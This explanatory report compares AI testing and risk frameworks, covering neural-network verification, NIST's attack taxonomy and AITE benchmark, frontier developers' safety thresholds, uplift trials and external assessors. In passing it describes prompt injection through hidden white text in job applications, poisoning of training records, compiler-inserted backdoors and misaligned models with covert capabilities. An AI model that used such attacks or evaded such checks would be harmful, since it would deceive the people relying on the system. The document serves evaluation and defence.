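A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b, and the system shortlists an applicant if the output is above 1. For one applicant, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the output is 1.5. To find out whether small errors in the inputs could change the decision, the engineers allow each input to vary by 0.1 in either direction.

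- The input a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so 2a lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
- The input b lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
- The output is lowest when 2a is lowest and b is highest: 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2.
- The output is highest when 2a is highest and b is lowest: 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.

The output always lies between 1.2 and 1.8, so it never crosses the decision boundary at 1. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to prove this for infinitely many pairs of inputs. A thousand random trials would also have found no failure, but they could not have ruled one out.

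Engineers can use the same calculation to find how much error the unit tolerates. If both inputs can vary by up to r, the lowest possible output is 1.5 − 3r, which stays above 1 as long as r is less than one sixth, or about 0.17. The draft of ISO/IEC 42119-3 describes a tool called FANNet that checks a whole trained network for this kind of noise tolerance.

The proof applies only within the range, so it does not cover an applicant whose value for a is wrong by 0.5. It also does not show that the decision was right. The proof would still hold if the unit consistently underrated warehouse experience.

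Intervals become less precise when calculations follow one another. If a later unit subtracts a from the first unit's output, 2a − b, the true result is a − b, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. But an interval method that keeps only the first output's range, 1.2 to 1.8, has to allow for the lowest output together with the highest a, although these cannot occur at the same time. The resulting range is 0.1 to 0.9, twice as wide as the true one. If the decision boundary were at 0.2, the method would fail to prove a property that holds.

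Interval arithmetic is a simple form of abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with a coarser description that is easier to calculate with. Such methods are sound, meaning that if they report that a property holds, it does. They are often incomplete, meaning they can fail to confirm a true property. Engineers can then refine the description and try again.

Engineers can also use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. They give it the permitted inputs, the network's calculations and the opposite of what they want to prove. In the example, these are 0.9 ≤ a ≤ 1.1 and 0.4 ≤ b ≤ 0.6, y = 2a − b, and y ≤ 1. If the solver establishes that no values satisfy all the conditions, the property holds. If it finds such values, they show engineers a specific input for which the property fails, which is often more helpful than a failure rate.

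Solvers are more precise than abstract interpretation but scale less well to large networks because of the activation functions between layers. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a solver may have to consider two cases for each unit. Fifty units whose input could be positive or negative give 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but verifying these networks is NP-hard, and no known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

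### Why proofs remain hard for large models

Large language models have billions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, which is far too many for these methods to work well. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden faults that an attacker builds into a model's structure, puts the practical limit at roughly ten million. Above that, verifiers either run out of time or return ranges too wide to prove anything. The public benchmarks for verification tools rarely include models above 100 million parameters, so tool builders are under little pressure to support larger ones.

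Text inputs add another difficulty because an applicant can write almost anything, whereas the permitted inputs in the interval example formed two short ranges of numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and look at outputs would, in the worst case, have to try a number of inputs proportional to the size of the whole set.

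One way around this, according to the same paper, is to restrict the inputs to a set with a known structure. The retailer could replace the free-text application with a form on which applicants choose one of four shifts, answer yes or no to whether they have a driving licence, and enter their years of experience as a whole number from 0 to 50. That leaves 4 × 2 × 51 = 408 possible applications. An engineer could run every one in minutes and know exactly what the system does in each case, without any special mathematics. However, applicants could no longer explain anything in their own words.

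Builders can also make proofs easier by imposing a Lipschitz bound, which limits the change in a model's output to a fixed multiple of the change in its input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that the easier proofs don't justify this restriction for language models, because they work by paying close attention to some words and little to others. For example, adding "not" to a sentence should change the output a lot.

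Other researchers are trying to extend these methods. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the work over several processors. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) aim for tighter approximations of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Faster tools would still leave gaps, because a proof applies only to the network as the engineers described it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes attacks in which a compiler, the program that translates the network into machine instructions, inserts a backdoor afterwards.

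Researchers also disagree about whether certain guarantees are possible, regardless of computing power. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), who works at NIST, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev concludes that no set of guardrails (filters that block unwanted prompts or outputs) can be robust against all adversarial prompts.

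According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), an exact guard that sees the prompt is possible only if the policy it has to enforce is decidable, meaning that some procedure always determines whether an output is allowed. A ban on 500 particular phrases is decidable, because a program can compare the output with the list. A ban on code that would ever delete a file, whatever its input, is undecidable, because no general procedure can work out what every program will do when it runs.

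The second account is more useful for writing a test. Even where a perfect guard is impossible, the theorems don't determine how often a real one fails, and a guard that fails once in ten million prompts may be good enough for a recruiter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends that a policy specify which errors are tolerable, at what rate, under what use and against which adversary. These details define an acceptance threshold. Work such as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) fits this approach because it seeks to bound probabilities instead of proving safety for every input.

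Formal checks currently suit small networks and components with narrow inputs. ISO/IEC note that several safety standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. A vendor whose product is built around a language model has to rely mainly on statistical tests and red-teaming.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Red teams can learn which attacks exist from NIST's draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, SP 2400-102, which classifies attacks and the measures against them. It continues an earlier series whose last edition was *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

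The classification depends on the type of machine learning, the life-cycle stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For example, an applicant who hides instructions in white text attacks a system in operation to get a better rank. The applicant controls a single file and may know nothing about the model. Someone who inserts false records into the vendor's archive of past applications attacks during training. This requires access to the data but can affect every later decision. Removing invisible text from files can defend against the first attack but does nothing against the second.

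A vendor could record which attack categories in NIST's taxonomy its red team has tried. Buyers could then see which ones remain untested, and vendors could describe their work in the same terms. The taxonomy isn't a test procedure, though, because it doesn't specify how many attacks to attempt, how skilled the attackers should be or what counts as success. NIST intends it to inform other standards and practice guides, which could add these details.

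### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests AI models. Developers can submit a model, and organisations with suitable data can propose a task. NIST keeps the test data hidden so that developers cannot train their models on them, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which use images and text as input.

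| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The specification for the third test, which NIST (2026) issued in May, shows how much a complete procedure has to settle. The model receives three frames from a video in chronological order, along with a fixed prompt, and has to answer whether they show evidence of a public safety event. NIST compares the answers with those of people who watched the videos, which are scripted. It then calculates a cost from the share of events the model missed and the share of harmless scenes in which it raised a false alarm:

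cost = miss rate + β × false alarm rate

The factor β depends on how bad each type of error is and how rare events are. NIST gives a miss a weight of 1 and a false alarm a weight of 20, and assumes that 1% of scenes contain an event, so β = (20 ÷ 1) × (0.99 ÷ 0.01) = 1,980. A model that always outputs "no" misses every event and raises no false alarms, which gives it a score of 1, so any useful model should score below 1.

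This is a demanding standard. A model that misses 10% of events and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless scenes has a cost of 0.10 + 1.98 = 2.08, which is worse than a model that always answers "no". Since the test has only 3,000 trials, a single false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the cost and can change a model's standing considerably. NIST estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping and reports it, and readers should check it alongside the results.

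The weights are also open to argument. They surprisingly treat a false alarm, which takes up some of a dispatcher's time, as 20 times worse than an emergency that nobody notices. If the weights were reversed, β would be 4.95 and the same model would have a cost of about 0.105, far better than always answering "no". Even a fully specified procedure can therefore rest on a debatable judgment about which errors matter. The weights are public, so anyone can recalculate the score with different ones if NIST publishes both error rates.

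AITE is small so far. According to NIST's road map (2026), it started with results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks. None of the current tasks would help the retailer. An association of employers could offer NIST a set of warehouse applications as a new task, although in the early phases NIST will select proposals partly by how easily it can add them.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessment when no shared test covers their use. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts an organisation wants to measure. The retailer could use the method to design a trial with its own recruiters and applications. A competitor that followed the same four stages would probably design a different trial, so nobody could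 compare the two results directly.

### Level of specification

The ratings here apply to the property that each document mainly covers.

| Document | Property | What engineers obtain | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Accuracy | Measures such as precision, recall and F1 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Fairness | Differences between groups | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness | A proof for a range of inputs, or a counterexample | 3 |
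| AITE test specification | Accuracy on one task | A score on hidden data, with its uncertainty | 3 |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Security | A classification of attacks, without a measurement | 1 |

The first four are at the same level but differ in how much they leave open. Two vendors that apply TS 4213 calculate the F1 score in the same way, but each may use its own applications, so the vendor with the easier ones can score higher. In AITE, NIST also fixes the data, the prompt and the scoring. Of these documents, only the AITE specifications are a complete test procedure, and even they don't set a pass mark.

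Standards for security testing are less developed because the part of the 42119 series on red-teaming is unfinished. Until it is published, a buyer who wants comparable attack results from several vendors has to write the test procedure into the contract or hire one firm to attack all the products.

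## What do the developers of the most capable models commit to test?

Test standards mostly cover properties that a buyer wants, such as accuracy and robustness. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models, also test for abilities they hope a model lacks, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon. They describe these tests and how they will respond to the results in frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one.

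### How they differ from the general frameworks

NIST and ISO/IEC wrote their frameworks for any organisation that uses AI. A frontier safety framework applies only to the models of the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. It covers a few severe risks and leaves out most of what could go wrong with a product.

The general standards fit these models poorly. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, primarily address narrow systems. The job-application system has one purpose, so the retailer can work out how it might fail. The developer of a general model has to consider what any user might do with it, including unintended uses.

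Frontier frameworks base safeguards on what a model can do. A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The developer tests a new model and judges whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model.

| Company | Framework | Main risks | Name for the thresholds |
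|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | Critical Capability Levels |

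A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. The frameworks overlap a good deal. For example, OpenAI's High level for biology resembles the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, since both concern help for people with only basic training. Google DeepMind adds "early warning" tests, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level.

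Most thresholds are verbal descriptions, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes some figures for automated AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9, so doubling the speed would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. Anthropic does not specify how to measure the combined gain, although the figures look like an acceptance threshold, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

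Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns elsewhere, for instance in its rules for users. So even if the vendor had built its job-application system on Anthropic's model Claude, the policy would not help the retailer find out whether the shortlist is fair.

Companies adopt these frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now refer to them. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and a vaguely worded commitment is harder to violate.

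### From a written threshold to a verdict

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it abbreviates as CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.

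CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world, and a model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place. Anthropic measures the model's effect against a world in which the best available AI dates from 2023. The fixed date is useful because a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could find a small difference every time and miss the large cumulative change.

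Anthropic's policy does not name a test or a score for either threshold. The first version, from 2023, was more specific. For instance, it required staff to use 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the tests it had specified in advance with a requirement to make a case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold they stand for, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

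The tests appear in the system cards instead. Anthropic listed about ten kinds in one earlier card, including:

- long written tasks in virology
- questions that combine text and images
- problems in computational biology
- a trial with human participants
- red-teaming by experts, including some with a US government centre

In expert red-teaming of this kind, specialists work with the model on a difficult problem and judge how useful its help is. A computer can score many of the other tests.

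Verdicts became harder to reach in 2026 as the models improved. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdicts on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5, partly because it judged the model no riskier in this area than Mythos 5. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again treated the model as reaching CB-1.

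Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be "CB-1 but not CB-2", with "some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, finds that this verdict rests mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find dated from May 2026. An outsider with access to the model and the questions could repeat an automated test, but could not easily repeat an expert's impression that the model's ideas were mediocre.

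In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, CB-2, either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable because, by Anthropic's account, no model has reached CB-2, so nobody has seen the tests return a correct positive result. The company can check whether human specialists pass them, but a model might replace a specialist in a way the tests do not measure, for example by quickly trying thousands of mediocre ideas.

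Anthropic decides internally whether its risk assessments are adequate. Under its policy, the company's experts assess the risks, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, receive the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

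If a model were judged to meet CB-2, that would also change less than one might expect. Anthropic commits to extending protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to giving policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not.

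### Uplift studies

Both CB thresholds concern uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. A model can answer difficult virology questions but provide little uplift if the user still can't carry out the work or could have found the answers online. Uplift studies measure this difference directly by setting two groups of participants the same task, giving only one group the model, and comparing the results.

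The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

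Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that participants who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as the control group. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards. However, the groups were so small that one or two unusually able participants could have shifted the result considerably. The trial also measured plans, and a person who writes a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

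In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without AI models from mid-2025. Both groups could use the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of these tasks.

In the group with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

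These percentages come from only nine successes in the whole trial. By a rough calculation, the models could have lowered the completion rate for the core set by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as six, and a six-point rise would almost double it. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

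It also provides little evidence about Mythos 5.2, which is more than a year newer. Because the participants were novices, the result is relevant to CB-1 but hardly to CB-2. A comparable trial for CB-2 would need several well-funded teams of scientists working for a long time on something close to a forbidden project. This may be why Anthropic relies on red-teaming for CB-2.

Researchers do not yet have a standard way to run these studies. The two trials differ in their participants, tasks and scoring, so comparing a ratio of 2.5 from one with a difference of −1.4 percentage points from the other would be meaningless. On 24 November, NIST's centre CAISSI asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide, SP 2400-801, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A shared guide could make later trials easier to compare, particularly if it leads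 researchers to report the smallest effect they could have detected.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French organisation SaferAI, graded all twelve company frameworks. They adapted their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

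They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Measures against loss of control over an AI system were also weak, and were often only plans for research. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

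The graders scored companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, so a score of 34% doesn't measure how safe a company is. They recorded whether each commitment was present without judging its quality, and they acknowledge that scoring was partly subjective. A company could reasonably dispute the criteria, which follow a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the graders. The comparison with the best existing practices is harder to dismiss, because each of those commitments has already been made by at least one competitor.

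In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (September 2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues classified each provision of the framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. They concluded that the framework demands no evaluation of any risk and requests some evaluation in only three of 24 risk categories from academic literature. It also allows OpenAI's chief executive to reject the safety recommendations of the company's internal advisory group.

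Coggins and colleagues support the most important finding, about the chief executive, with OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations, and may also decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, but Coggins and colleagues consider it a weak check because, they write, the chief executive co-leads it. Their claim about who leads the committee appears to be mistaken, since OpenAI announced in September 2024 that it would become independent, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as its chair.

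Some of the paper's other findings depend on its method. It argues that the framework cannot demand anything, partly because it is just a PDF file, but the same is true of every voluntary framework, including NIST's. Because OpenAI dropped the "medium" level from the document, the paper also concludes that the company "encourages" the release of models with medium-level dangerous capabilities, though "allows" would be more accurate. OpenAI presents the framework as one part of a larger set of safety measures, so the lack of an evaluation for 21 categories does not prove that the company ignores those risks.

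Both assessments predate important revisions. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

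That argument may be right, but it also makes it easier for a company to justify going ahead. Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measured their risks against those of competitors. Anthropic limits this danger somewhat by promising to delay development in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The revised policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more information than before, although the company's promise about what it will do is now weaker.

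### Safety cases and embedded assessors

OpenAI also changed its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A required review goes further than the advisory process that Coggins and colleagues criticised, but it protects the public only if the reviewers can refuse approval and the chief executive cannot simply overrule them.

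Stelling and colleagues distinguish arguments that a model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2 relies on the model being unable to cause the harm, so it will no longer hold once a model becomes capable enough. For CB-1, the company already has to rely on its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its section on misaligned AI consists of eight main claims, some with sub-claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. A critic can challenge one claim and see which conclusions depend on it, which is difficult with a general assurance that a model is safe. The company still chooses the claims and gathers most of the evidence, so the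 critic needs access to more than the published text.

Developers have begun to give some outsiders that access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

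OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning about a model is most useful before its release. The scope also matters, because assessors cannot report on testing they are not allowed to examine.

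The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can publish its findings, apart from the redacted parts, but it can't stop a release. Its influence depends on whether customers, employees and governments react.

Anthropic's rules require an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. They see the report with almost no redactions and write a public assessment, which must cover whether the redactions were reasonable. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has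 followed its procedures. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this check does not cover whether the models are safe.

### Level of specification

The three companies' frameworks are at level 2 for dangerous capabilities. Each company evaluates its models for the risks it has named, but can choose and replace the tests. Their capability thresholds fall short of level 4, although they resemble it in that a model can cross them. An outsider could not apply the thresholds without also knowing which test to use and which score would count as crossing.

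Accuracy and fairness are at level 0 because the companies wrote these frameworks for other risks. Robustness and security reach level 2 in Anthropic's policy, but mainly for its safeguards. Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust" as its first version and keeps testing them with red teams. It does not specify how to compare the old and new filters, so the commitment has no fixed test.

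## How do the frameworks differ in scope and depth?

The frameworks apply to different systems and different risks. The retailer could use the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, ALTAI, the Canadian questionnaire or AI Verify for its job-application system, but a frontier safety framework would cover only a few severe risks of any language model inside the product. A topic missing from one of these documents may therefore be an omission, or it may just be outside the document's scope.

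### Requirements at each life cycle stage

This table merges some of the eight stages of ISO/IEC 22989. The Canada column covers the questionnaire and the 2023 text of the directive that requires it.

| Stage | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | ALTAI | Canada | AI Verify | Frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, design and development | Describe purpose, setting and tolerated risk | Assess risks and impacts, write requirements | Assess effects on fundamental rights, check data | Complete the questionnaire | Process checks | Name severe risks and thresholds |
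| Verification and validation | Evaluate eight properties, document results | Define measures and criteria for their use | Answer questions on attacks, reliability and fairness | Test for bias, peer review from Level II | Run software tests | Test for dangerous capabilities |
| Deployment | Decide whether to proceed | Meet the organisation's own requirements | Tell users what accuracy to expect | Update and publish answers, get approval from Level III | Report without a pass mark | Add safeguards above a threshold |
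| Operation | Monitor, handle appeals and incidents | Monitor performance, keep logs | Monitor accuracy | Monitor outcomes, review answers | Process checks | Keep testing safeguards (Anthropic) |
| Retirement | Have a procedure | Record who has the skills | State how long security updates last | None | No test | None |

All six documents have an entry for verification and validation, but the work involved differs greatly. The testing control in ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a plan, while a vendor that runs AI Verify gets measurements. A buyer therefore can't distinguish the frameworks by asking only whether they cover testing.

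The frameworks also differ in who approves a deployment. Only Canada's directive requires approval from outside the organisation, since a department needs the Treasury Board's approval to deploy a Level IV system. Under the others, the organisation decides for itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can withhold a certificate but can't stop a vendor from selling its product.

The frameworks cover retirement the least, and only NIST calls for a procedure for it. Data and models that remain after a system is switched off could cause harm. The vendor may still hold old applications and a model trained on them. A frontier model would be as dangerous if stolen after retirement as before.

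Judgments about coverage depend on which stages and documents a researcher counts. Xia and colleagues classified the AI RMF and ALTAI as covering all stages, but their list ended with operation and monitoring, so a framework could qualify without mentioning retirement. They found that the Canadian tool covered only planning, design and testing, which was fair for the questionnaire, but the directive also requires monitoring.

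### Levels of specification compared

The next table uses the scale from 0 (silent) to 4 (sets an acceptance threshold).

| Document | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness | Security | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALTAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Verify | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Frontier frameworks | 0 | 2 (Anthropic's safeguards) | 0 | 2 (Anthropic's safeguards) | 0 |

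Explainability is the degree to which people can find out how a system reached its output. The AI RMF is at level 2 because the organisation should explain, validate and document the model. ISO/IEC 42001 is at level 1 because it covers checking whether people can interpret the output only in guidance that an organisation may replace. ALTAI is also at level 1, though a more generous reader could put it at 2. It includes a question about whether the team surveys users on their understanding, but a survey is an evaluation and not a test in NIST's sense. Canadian departments must explain decisions to the people affected, but don't have to test the explanations. AI Verify is at level 3 because its software calculates how much each input contributed to the output, although that doesn't show whether a recruiter would understand the result.

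None of the 30 ratings is a 4, and all three 3s belong to AI Verify. No framework rates above level 2 on security. For example, NIST's Generative AI Profile names the attack that a retailer would face from hidden text in applications, but none of the six frameworks gives a procedure for testing it that two vendors would carry out in the same way.

Frameworks with the same rating can impose different obligations. ALTAI and the AI RMF have almost the same ratings, but a team can answer "no" to every ALTAI question about testing and still have completed the list. Canada's 2 for fairness, by contrast, comes from a rule that federal departments must follow. Averaging a row doesn't make sense because the steps on the scale aren't equal.

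Among the five general frameworks, those with the most outside pressure to comply tend to be the least specific. Canada's directive is mandatory for departments, and a company can lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, yet these two have the lowest ratings for specificity. AI Verify has the highest, and nobody has to use it. Five documents are too few to establish a rule, but none of them gives the retailer both outside pressure and detail.

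### What a crosswalk leaves out

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. A company that already follows one framework can use a crosswalk to see which of its documents might also work for the other and which subjects it still has to cover. NIST's crosswalk from the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 lists each AI RMF subcategory beside the numbers and titles of related ISO/IEC clauses. Numbers that begin with B refer to the guidance in Annex B, so B.6.2.4 is the guidance for control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation.

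Some matches are close. NIST matches Measure 2.5, under which an organisation demonstrates that its system is valid and reliable, to B.6.2.4 and the guidance on deployment, technical documentation and information for users. A vendor with good records in those four areas would have much of what it needs for Measure 2.5.

Under Measure 2.11, the organisation evaluates the system's fairness and documents the results. In the crosswalk, NIST lists only B.5.4 and B.5.5 for this measure, and these controls call for a description of how the system might affect individuals, groups and society. The vendor could therefore tick Measure 2.11 if its impact assessment said, "The system may disadvantage older applicants; likelihood: medium." A retailer given the completed crosswalk would still not know the shortlisting rates for older and younger applicants, because the vendor could write that sentence without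 calculating them.

Security has more matches but no more depth. Beside Measure 2.7, NIST lists seven items:

- data for development
- roles and responsibilities
- alignment with other policies
- the impact assessment process
- objectives for responsible development
- documentation of the design
- objectives for responsible use

The seven items do not include verification and validation, so a vendor could have a file for each one without ever having tested its own system by attacking it.

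Only seven of the Measure function's 22 subcategories map to B.6.2.4. Eight of the 22 each cover a property of the system, and of these only validity and safety map to it. Measure 2.9, on explainability, does not, although its wording includes "validated". The strangest case is Measure 2.3, on measuring performance in conditions similar to those of deployment. NIST matches it to data quality and to operation and monitoring instead. A team that relied on these two matches might not measure performance until the system was already rejecting real applicants.

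A crosswalk can also omit a relevant connection. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 advises carrying a fairness objective through to verification and validation. This advice is in B.6.1.2, the guidance on objectives for responsible development, which NIST does not list beside Measure 2.11. The fairness match therefore makes ISO/IEC 42001 look slightly weaker than it is. The match for Govern 1.7, on taking systems out of service, makes the standard look stronger than it is. NIST pairs it with the guidance on operation and monitoring, so a reader would wrongly assume that ISO/IEC 42001 has a comparable requirement for retirement.

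These problems come partly from the format. The table has no column for the strength of a match, so an ISO/IEC clause that covers a whole outcome looks the same as one that only touches on it. The table also doesn't distinguish requirements from guidance, and it contains some clerical errors. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches, and B.2.2 is titled "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another.

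Readers who match NIST entries to ISO/IEC entries can show many of the differences in depth by writing the level of specification beside each entry. For the fairness entries, they would write 2 for NIST and 1 for ISO/IEC, showing that documentation prepared for one may not be enough for the other. They would have to repeat this for new versions, because matches to version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework will no longer be reliable if NIST changes the subcategories in version 2.0.

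### Sixteen frameworks in 2022

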